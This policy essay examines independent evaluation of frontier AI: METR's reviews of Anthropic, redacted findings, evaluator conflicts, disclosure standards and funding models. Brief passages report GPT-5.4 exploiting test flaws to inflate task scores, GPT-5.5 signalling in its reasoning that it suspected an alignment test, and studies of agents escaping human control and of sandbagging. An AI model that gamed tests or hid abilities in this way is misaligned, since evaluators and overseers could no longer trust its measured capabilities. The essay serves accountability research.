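Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, but say they changed no conclusions. Anthropic's restraint is to its credit, although the public sees only the reviews that developers choose not to veto. An evaluator who knows about the veto may also soften a draft before the developer reads it. Anthropic therefore made a real concession when it gave up the veto in the October 15 agreement, even if it had never used it.

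These reviews make it hard to argue that METR simply tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. However, in both of its autumn reviews of Anthropic's risk report, METR criticized the company's reasoning or wording and still agreed that the risk was low. An honest evaluator might well reach that verdict, but so might one that felt free to criticize the arguments and hesitated to call a model dangerous.

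### What METR could not publish in November

On November 5, METR published a report on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report shows how much a developer can withhold from the public while giving an evaluator unusually good access, though it was not a behavioral evaluation. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

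METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its evidence included an index that combines benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

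Readers can examine the benchmark estimates, but not much of the evidence behind METR's overall judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions and to say whether they depended significantly on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

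Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a plausible safety reason, but the same information would also help Anthropic's competitors take its customers. Readers who cannot see a redacted passage cannot tell which concern mattered more.

The terms for this report were broader than the ones Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because the work began in August.

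| METR's work | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20 | Veto the review or redact any part | Made no redactions |
| Research acceleration report, November 5 | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Future reports under the terms announced October 15 | Require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | |

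Some of the evidence might still have been missing under the narrower terms. Anthropic could argue, for example, that an estimate of algorithmic progress reveals something about its models' architecture, even though it is not customer data or legal advice. Much will depend on how the agreement defines each category.

Evaluators can correct a developer's public statements even in a heavily redacted report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested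 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

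A developer can also limit an evaluation by changing its scope. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so there was no finding to redact. If METR had not disclosed the change, readers would not have known about the planned check.

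### Parliament asks about the redactions

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask on what basis it had redacted METR's report. On December 4, Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers.

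White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, says in the letter that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's findings and that the committee is right to examine the subject. White also accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

The committee has good reason to want more than that. Earlier the same week, Amodei had proposed principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Lawmakers considering such a limit need to know how fast the process is going and how to measure it. Anthropic is asking them to legislate on a problem while withholding some of the best evidence about it.

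Anthropic's refusal is easier to defend if the redacted passages describe methods that other companies could copy, because publishing them might speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow down. But in its letter, Anthropic refuses to show the passages to either the committee or the public, and it does not offer a confidential briefing or suggest a government body that could read the full text. The committee must therefore trust METR's judgment and trust that Anthropic removed only what it needed to.

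Some people at METR share the worry about relying on private judgment, including Ajeya Cotra, who raised it in a personal essay six weeks before the November report. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are too few specific claims to check and no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. On this view, the field needs public evidence to develop standards at all. An accountant can keep a client's books confidential because other accountants know what a proper audit involves, but nobody yet knows what a proper audit for AI misalignment would involve.

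### What might make METR lenient?

METR's critics point to its social ties, its small team and its dependence on access that developers can withdraw. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC, METR's parent organization at the time. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister. These grants went to an earlier organization and do not show that anyone has influenced METR's findings. But the ties might surprise a reader who knew only that METR was an independent nonprofit.

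In a more immediate example from the November report, one member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and received an offer before declining it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work. Those steps were sensible but would not catch every effect, because a reviewer can check what someone wrote more easily than which questions that person decided not to pursue. Bak-Coleman had this kind of conflict in mind when objecting that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard does not cover pending job offers.

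*Embedded Assessments* mentions contractual cooling-off periods as a way to protect developers' secrets, presumably by keeping evaluators from moving straight to a competitor. A similar rule could stop evaluators from joining the company they had just evaluated. But few people have the right skills, and some of them might refuse to become evaluators on those terms.

The size of its team limits what METR can see. Two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks provide about 28 person-weeks, which is not much for studying research across an entire AI company. A small team also depends on employees to tell it where to look. METR can do more with six people in Anthropic's offices, but it would lose a sixth of that team if one of them left to work for Anthropic.

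METR acknowledged in the November report that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. It has also long wanted stronger guarantees than developers gave it. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and says third-party evaluators need formal arrangements and commitments on access. The October agreement partly meets that need. Anthropic has announced it publicly, so ending it after a harsh report would be embarrassing, but that is weaker protection than a law or a contract that Anthropic could not cancel.

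Working with several developers gives METR some protection too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies start operating outside human control. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. If one company refused to take part next time, METR could still report on the others, and readers would notice the absence.

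The research acceleration report is a weak test of METR's independence because Anthropic may have welcomed its main finding. Rapid progress supports Amodei's case for slowing the industry down and makes Anthropic's products look impressive. The May and October reviews are better evidence, since they found fault with Anthropic's arguments that its models were safe. A stronger test would come if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagreed.

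### A nonprofit without fees and a consultancy with them

On September 18, Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes looking for ways to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work, an average of at least $200 million a year each. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

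*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic deserves credit for saying so, although it has enough money to help create a pooled fund.

Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc notes that it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When the two companies announced an earlier partnership, Anthropic called Accenture a premier partner for AI coding and said they would sell a joint service to help companies adopt it. They also agreed to invest together in a center within Accenture for designing new products based on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude often deceived its users, Accenture's salespeople would have to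 explain this to clients.

This arrangement appears to fall short of the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions, which rule out other significant business between a developer and its embedded evaluators. Anthropic set itself a similar standard in its October update, which says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it could still lose a valuable partnership.

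Accenture does have some advantages. It can hire and train far more people than METR, and it knows how businesses use AI, which should help it design realistic tests. Its clients would be angry to learn that it had hidden a serious fault in a product it recommended. It also isn't tied to a single developer. According to TechInformed, it named OpenAI as one of its primary AI partners eight days before the earlier deal with Anthropic. Accenture therefore has less reason to favor Anthropic over OpenAI, but it would profit if businesses trusted both companies' models.

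METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report and says it accepts no funding from frontier developers. It does accept free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped providing free use, METR's work would cost more.

Losing access would hurt METR more. Donors presumably support it partly because it has access that other researchers lack, so a dispute with one or two developers could eventually cost it donations as well. METR therefore still has an incentive to stay on good terms with developers, though a weaker one than if they were paying clients. Accenture also needs Anthropic's permission, and it has fees and a business partnership to lose.

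## What should an evaluator disclose with each result?

Readers of a report by METR or Accenture can look up some of the evaluator's ties to AI developers. But much of what shaped a particular result, such as the fee, the settings and the failed runs, becomes public only if the evaluator discloses it.

### Money, other ties and the choice of test

An evaluator should report how much the developer paid, what the payment covered and what the developer provided for free. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends listing in-kind support, including API access to models, and flagging any support from a company whose product is under evaluation. An evaluator that disclosed only payments could truthfully write "we received no payment" after accepting API credits worth more than a fee.

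The evaluator should also list its other contracts, investments and pending job offers involving the developer, since some evaluators, such as Accenture, have a business partnership to protect in addition to their fee.

Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) give an unusually full disclosure in *IB²*. They work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and they ranked eleven systems from other companies on office work such as reading spreadsheets. They report that Iterate.ai paid the whole computing bill of $245.99, that no vendor gave them credits or early access, and that they offered no vendor a chance to reply before publication. They left Iterate's products out of the ranking but concede that this does not remove the conflict. Iterate had built the test to check its own systems, so the questions may suit some designs better than others.

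A developer that can't influence the grading may still choose the subject of the test. If it knows that its model flatters users but seldom invents facts, it can commission a test of invented facts and get an honest, favorable report. The evaluator should therefore say who proposed the subject. It should also say who wrote the questions and who ran the model, because a listed participant may not have checked the result. In a 2025 exercise by a network of government institutes, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no record that they ran any models.

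### The version, the settings and the access

A model's name doesn't fully identify what the evaluator tested. Stenstrom and colleagues ran the same model through three hosting companies, and it scored 26, 62 and 68 out of 100. They later found that the first host accepted at most four images per request, though some tasks needed 13, and that the second cut off very long answers. They ran the test only once on each host, so chance may explain some of the gap. A host could distort an honesty test in the same way by cutting off an answer just before a statement of uncertainty.

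The evaluator should also state what it couldn't examine. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it was not hiding its abilities. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. These signs appeared in 52% of the samples from this test and in none of the comparison samples. An evaluator without access to the reasoning could have reported only that the model answered correctly.

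### Every run, including the abandoned ones

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes a hypothetical case in which a report loses data without anyone planning it. A developer intends to run ten trials, technical faults spoil three, and everyone else at the company is ready to launch, so the staff report five. If the other seven trials were valid, the staff could choose five of them in 21 ways. Suppose each of the seven had 100 conversations, and the model lied in 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 of them respectively. The lie rate is 4.3% over all seven trials, but 3.4% over the five with the fewest lies.

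A list of all runs, with a reason for each one the evaluator dropped, lets readers see when a reported score replaced others. Stenstrom and colleagues published such a list, which shows that the official score of 68 replaced two lower scores that might otherwise have gone unreported.

Preregistration is a stronger safeguard because the evaluator commits to a plan before seeing any results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it best practice for evaluators to decide on their experiments, and even draft their reports, before they start work on the model. For an honesty test, the plan would include the definition of a lie, the number of conversations and the passing mark. The evaluator could still change the plan for a good reason, but readers would see the change. Registering the plan publicly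 would also make an unfavorable evaluation harder to hide, as registration may have done for drug trials.

The same guidance tells evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust the prompts and keeping the rest for the final score. If an evaluator tries ten wordings and reports the best score on the same questions, that score will be partly due to luck, as it is when a developer publishes the best of 27 leaderboard scores.

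### Grades, margins and edits

Readers need to know which person or model graded the answers, what instructions the grader had and how often people agreed with the grades. They also need the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, so that a hospital, for example, can penalize mistakes more heavily than the evaluator did.

An evaluator should disclose a margin of error with each result so that readers don't treat a small difference as real. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scored 87% may be no better.

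Finally, the evaluator should say whether the developer could edit, delay or block the report, and what changes the developer requested. METR was able to tell readers that Anthropic had removed much of its best evidence, but an evaluator with a confidential contract might not be free to do so. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a report is complete or contains only what the developer approved.

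### What the existing standards require

AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, deals mainly with the conditions under which evaluators work. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes it, an evaluator must at least be able to send a model open-ended queries, and ideally should see its internals. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Its methods must be transparent. If a report addressed each condition, readers could tell whether "we found no deception" followed a thorough search or a rushed one.

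*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that covers more of the relationship between evaluator and developer. It has six headings: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, evaluators should justify their choices and state assumptions and limitations.

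*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is more technically detailed but has a narrower subject. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report should give the exact model version, the number of runs, a sample question, a description of the grader, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. It earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a thorough description of a bad test can earn full marks.

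*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published results, marks what is missing, and notes whether the developer or a third party reported each result. The software relies less on evaluators filling in forms, which few have been willing to do, and makes it possible to monitor thousands of models. However, it can't find an abandoned run that nobody published.

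| Document | Main subject | Payment and conflicts of interest | Tests of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | The circumstances of any evaluation | Asks for both | Included |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological capability tests | No item | Not covered |
| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | Separates developers' results from third parties' | Any published benchmark |
| International network's guidance | Automatically graded tests | No item | Excluded |
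| OpenAI's playbook | Capabilities and safeguards | No item | Left for later work |

An honesty evaluator therefore has to adapt some of these rules, which others wrote mostly for capability tests. The international network's advice on adjusting prompts, for example, is largely about drawing out abilities that a model doesn't show under ordinary settings. An honesty evaluator wants to know how often the model lies in normal use and how often it lies under pressure. It should report the two rates separately, because the rate from prompts tuned to provoke lies will overstate how often an ordinary customer hears one.

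### OpenAI's playbook

In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state the claim they are testing, the tools and instructions they gave the model, how much computing they allowed, and how they looked for errors. Much of this is good advice, even when it is inconvenient for OpenAI. OpenAI praises METR for reading GPT-5.4's transcripts. The model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after METR removed the successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

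OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run its models at least once with Codex, its programming tool. This is reasonable because testing with poor tools can make a dangerous model look harmless. But OpenAI also sells Codex, and better tools usually raise scores, so it benefits commercially if evaluators treat a strong setup as the normal one.

The playbook's omissions favor OpenAI more clearly. An evaluator could follow all of the playbook's advice without revealing that OpenAI had paid for the test, supplied free credits or required approval before publication. OpenAI knows these terms because it writes many of the contracts. Recommending that evaluators publish them would have made the playbook more useful for judging OpenAI.

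### How much do published reports disclose?

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on each part of their template. The reports scored fairly well on explanations of what the evaluators had tested, averaging 1.25. They averaged 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15 on how the developer chose and paid the evaluators. Only three of the 20 included any information about selection, conflicts or contracts, and even those mostly described the people who had taken the test for comparison with the model.

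All three came from developers. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero on this item, although readers rely on those organizations for independence. Some of them may have thought their funding was obvious or had explained it elsewhere. Evaluators also had little official encouragement when the survey was done, since only eight of the 21 laws, policies and guidelines that Staufer and colleagues examined called for such disclosure. The survey is older than all the other standards described here, and practice may have improved since. In November 2026, for example, METR disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic.

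Technical reporting is also poor. Reuel and colleagues examined more than 100,000 results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the settings that control how a model generates its answers. When a developer and a third party reported the same result, the third party supplied 16.6% of these details and the developer supplied none.

These gaps matter because results often disagree. Where several organizations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 52% of cases. Honest evaluators could easily get different scores by using different settings, but readers can't tell whether that happened if the settings are missing. For 98% of model-benchmark pairs, there was only one source, so nobody could compare scores.

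### Keeping questions secret without asking for blind trust

Developers may train their models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. But if the evaluator keeps the questions secret, readers can't check whether they were fair or whether they were written before the results. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that readers can't disprove a score from a private test, and don't claim their own safeguards solve the problem.

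An evaluator can publish some questions and hold back the rest, as MASK does, so that readers can at least judge the style and difficulty. ISED recommends holding back a large share, because a developer can use the released questions to generate many similar ones for training.

Held-out questions also lose their value with use. To test a model through an API, the evaluator has to send the questions to the company that runs it, which is often the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that results are hard to trust when evaluators lack enough privacy. Stenstrom and colleagues used only services that offered not to retain their data, which protects the questions only if the provider keeps its word. They also used up their unseen questions during the study, so they had none left to confirm their finding that four of the test's seven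 parts no longer separated the best systems.

A trusted outsider can check details that aren't made public. Under STREAM, a developer that leaves dangerous details out of its report can give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. The same arrangement would work for honesty tests. A university could hold the questions and confirm that they match the published description, that the evaluator used all of them, and that they weren't trivially easy.

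The evaluator can also prove that it didn't change the questions later. Before the test, it runs the file of questions through a standard function such as SHA-256 and publishes the result, a 64-character string called a hash. Nobody can practically reconstruct a long file of questions from its hash, but changing a single comma would produce a completely different hash. When the evaluator shows the file to a custodian or the public, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A match proves that the file is the same, but not that the questions were any good. The evaluator could also cheat by publishing hashes of ten different tests and revealing only the one with the most convenient result, so the registered plan should name a single file.

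An evaluator that replaces its test every year could let everyone check the old questions by publishing them once the new ones are in use. The models tested may be obsolete by then, but knowing that rivals will eventually read the questions gives the evaluator a reason to write fair ones.

In blind testing, the developer never sees the questions. The US standards agency, NIST, started a program of this kind in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organizations supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. NIST plans to publish the scores with each model's name and a measure of uncertainty. This removes several temptations, because the developer doesn't choose the questions, see them or decide which results to publish. But the program is voluntary, so a developer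 that expects a bad score can stay away. It is also still small, having started with three tests and results from one model.

### Terms that forbid testing or publication

Some companies still prevent outsiders from publishing any results, much as database vendors did with the DeWitt clause. Stenstrom and colleagues had to withhold the name of the host on which their model scored 68 because the host's public terms prohibit benchmarking. They admit that third parties therefore cannot reproduce the score. They found no explicit ban on publishing comparisons in the public terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and the other services they had used, though a large customer's private contract may be stricter.

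Evaluators under contract to a developer face subtler limits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that agreements may include secrecy clauses and rules for storing, reviewing and deleting the evaluator's notes. Developers need some of these rules to protect trade secrets. But if a developer can order the notes destroyed, an evaluator may later be unable to defend a disputed finding. The paper mentions escrow, in which someone else keeps the notes, as one option.

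Researchers who test a model without an invitation have no agreement to protect them. This has led to proposals for a "safe harbor", a promise that researchers who follow certain rules will not be punished for their work. The promise would have to protect their access as well as shield them from lawsuits, because a researcher whose account is closed can't continue testing even if nobody sues. Developers could reasonably exclude people who steal data or publish instructions for a dangerous attack, but they would have a weaker case for excluding someone who only showed that a model gives deceptive answers.

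### A sample statement

The companies and figures in this disclosure statement are invented.

> Orrin, the developer of Orrin-4, paid Fairwater $180,000 for this test and provided $40,000 in model credits. Neither depended on the result. Fairwater also trains Orrin's staff under a separate $90,000 contract. No one who worked on the test owns Orrin shares or has discussed a job there in the past year. Orrin asked for a test of honesty about refunds. Fairwater wrote the scenarios, the definition of a lie and the passing mark (lies in at most 2% of conversations), and registered them before it received access. It tested the March 3 version of Orrin-4 through Orrin's API, with standard instructions and medium reasoning effort. The model lied in 60 of 2,000 conversations, or 3.0% (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 3.8%), and failed the test. It was evasive in another 140. Fairwater abandoned one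 earlier run, after 17 lies in 400 conversations, because a software fault was cutting answers short. A judge model from another developer graded every conversation. Two people regraded 200 of them and agreed with the judge model on 186. Fairwater had ten working days and could not read the model's reasoning. Orrin could correct errors and remove trade secrets but could not block publication. Orrin requested four changes, and Fairwater made one, which changed a date. A university holds the scenarios, and Fairwater published their hash on March 1. This result does not apply to later versions of Orrin-4.

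Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports and found none that stated when its findings would go out of date.

### When disclosure fails

A disclosure helps only if someone reads it, understands it and can check it. Every official report on the servers that used Intel's special compiler named the compiler version, but the inflated scores stood for many months. Staufer and colleagues concede that AI evaluators' disclosures are hard to verify. Readers of the sample statement would have to take Fairwater's word that it had abandoned only one run, unless someone else could inspect its records.

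Disclosure may make biased advice worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look gave them suggestions, but some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers gave higher suggestions when they had to disclose this incentive than when they didn't. Estimators who were told about the incentive allowed for the bias, but not by enough, and their estimates were less accurate than those of people who weren't told.

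One explanation is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned their listeners. This effect may be weaker in AI testing, because a professional evaluator has a reputation to protect and works under more scrutiny than a laboratory volunteer. The estimators' difficulty applies more directly, since a reader who learns that Orrin paid $180,000 still can't work out whether an evaluator with no ties to Orrin would have found a lie rate of 3% or 5%.

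## How should commercial evaluators be paid and owned?

A developer that pays for an evaluation could remove much of the incentive its payment creates by letting somebody else choose the evaluator. Disclosing the payment doesn't remove that incentive.

### Six sources of money

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Likely bias | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer (client-pays) | The developer | Leniency, to win the next job | Accenture at Anthropic |
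| Buyers or subscribers | The buyers | Findings that suit subscribers | Standard & Poor's bond ratings before 1974 |
| Insurers | The insurers | Neglect of harms that produce no claims | Car insurers' crash tests |
| Donors | The donors, who decide which evaluators to support | Attention to the donors' own worries | METR |
| Government | A public agency | The government's priorities | UK AISI |
| Many companies, through a pooled fund | An administrator | Pleasing the administrator | The new audit system in Gujarat |

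Buyers have good reason to want accurate results, but they find it hard to share the cost. Suppose a test costs $300,000 and would save each of 1,000 companies $1,000. The test is worth $1 million to them together, but each company would rather let the others pay and read the result in the press. If only 200 subscribe at $1,000 each, the evaluator can't afford to run the test. The evaluator could attract more subscribers by showing the results only to them, but then the public would learn nothing. Subscribers also can't give an evaluator access to an unreleased model. Funding by subscribers therefore works best for finished products and for buyers who can act together, such as a group of hospitals.

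Governments can pay for tests that no buyer would fund. Thurnherr and colleagues think public institutes are well suited to work that requires classified information or great independence from AI companies, but warn that they are expensive and do little to help outside evaluators grow. A government can also hire specialists or give them grants, though grants give it less control over quality. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, and it lists UK AISI among its supporters.

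### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues set out a detailed design for a compulsory pooled fund in November 2026. It has five main steps:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on the expected workload, including how many models a company has, how much they change and how complex the tests are.
2. A separate administrator collects the money. Neither the companies nor the evaluators help govern it, and a publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees.
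3. Qualified evaluators bid for each job by submitting a test plan. A committee rejects inadequate plans and compares prices only among the rest. The developer can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a necessary skill, but it can't choose the evaluator.
4. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data and when it delivers evidence that others can inspect. An evaluator earns nothing extra for a favorable verdict or for finding more faults.
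5. The administrator sets aside a protected reserve for repeat tests, incidents and disputed findings. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto its use.

The administrator pays the evaluators but doesn't receive their findings, because Kalkar and colleagues worry that seeing them could make it less impartial. This makes it hard for the administrator to favor evaluators whose conclusions it likes, unless those conclusions become public.

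The reserve need not be very large. If the fund pays for 100 evaluations at $500,000 each, repeating a fifth of them in full costs another $10 million, or a sixth of the $60 million total. But the proposal releases this money when documented risks or evidence call for it, so a lenient report that looks normal might never trigger a repeat test. The administrator should therefore commit part of the reserve to repeating evaluations chosen at random, as in Gujarat.

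Kalkar and colleagues all hold positions at organizations that work on AI evaluation, some of which might earn money from such a fund. The design does guard against some obvious abuses, for example by barring evaluators from voting on contracts or certifying their own competence.

### What the precedents show

Kalkar and colleagues cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as a precedent for the compulsory fee. Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Public companies must pay fees to support it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, oversees its funding. However, the fees pay for the PCAOB to supervise auditors, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The precedent shows that a law can make an industry pay for oversight, but not how well an administrator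 would assign evaluators.

Drug review is a similar case. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trial results. They can't choose a more lenient American regulator, but they still pay for many of the trials. The closest AI equivalent would be a developer that tested its own model and then paid a public agency to examine the results.

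The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, comes closer to what a pooled fund would need. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry fund it jointly, and its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. Carmakers and their regulator often want different answers, so joint funding makes it harder to dismiss a finding as the work of one side. But the institute mostly studies pollution in general. An AI fund would have to tell a particular company that its product had failed, and that company would have a much stronger reason to fight the result.

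Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions to remove posts, shows the weakness of voluntary funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years. It can't take that money back, but the board still relies on Meta to add more. A similar trust would protect evaluators from sudden retaliation, though perhaps not in the year before the money ran out.

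### The earlier proposal for an industry fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposes a fund that could start without a new law. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, choosing and paying the evaluators.

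Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The companies they had in mind were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to what large American companies pay for financial audits. It is much less than the $200 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation capacity. At 0.05%, a developer would need capital spending of $400 billion to contribute $200 million.

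The proposed voluntary fund could start quickly because it needs only a few willing developers. But a developer that disliked the fund's evaluators could stop contributing, and one that expected bad results might never join. An industry body would also influence the fund's first rules. The fund could still be a useful trial if its members committed their money for several years and agreed in advance to accept any qualified evaluator. Anthropic said it would prefer pooled or government funding, and making such a commitment would be a good way to show it.

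### Why an insurer wants the right answer

A developer that pays for a test usually hopes for a good result, whereas an insurer loses money if the result is too lenient or too harsh. Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, and an insurer that adds 20% for its costs and profit charges $120,000. If a lenient test puts the chance at 1%, the insurer charges $60,000 and can expect to pay out $40,000 more than it collects. If a harsh test puts the chance at 4%, the insurer quotes $240,000 and loses the customer to a better-informed competitor.

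The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, is trying to build a business on this incentive. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes its plan to combine a standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, and liability insurance priced according to the results. The company points to insurers' past role in electrical safety testing and car crash tests. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers faults such as made-up answers and leaks of private data. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get a policy backed by AIUC-1 certification. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks on a system.

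AIUC's commercial interests are more complicated than those of the insurer in the example. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to certify. AIUC and its auditors therefore gain from making certification attractive to clients. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money.

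That reply depends on who would pay the claims. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), traditional insurers were carrying the risk on their own balance sheets in February 2026. AIUC could still lose the insurers' trust if its certificates proved unreliable, but it wouldn't bear the full cost of a bad one. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, expected AIUC to lose money at first while it gathered data, so it may take years to tell whether early losses come from lenient testing or from entering a new market. The insurers that carry the risk could protect themselves by choosing the auditors or paying for repeat tests.

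Even a perfectly run insurer would care mainly about harms that lead to claims. If an assistant's flattery costs each of a million users $20 through bad decisions, the total harm is $20 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $20, so the insurer has little reason to pay for a flattery test. Its interest in disasters is also limited, because under a policy that pays at most $10 million, a $1 billion accident costs the insurer the same as a $10 million one. TBPN Digest reports that Kvist expects government to remain the insurer of last resort for the largest AI losses, as it is for nuclear accidents.

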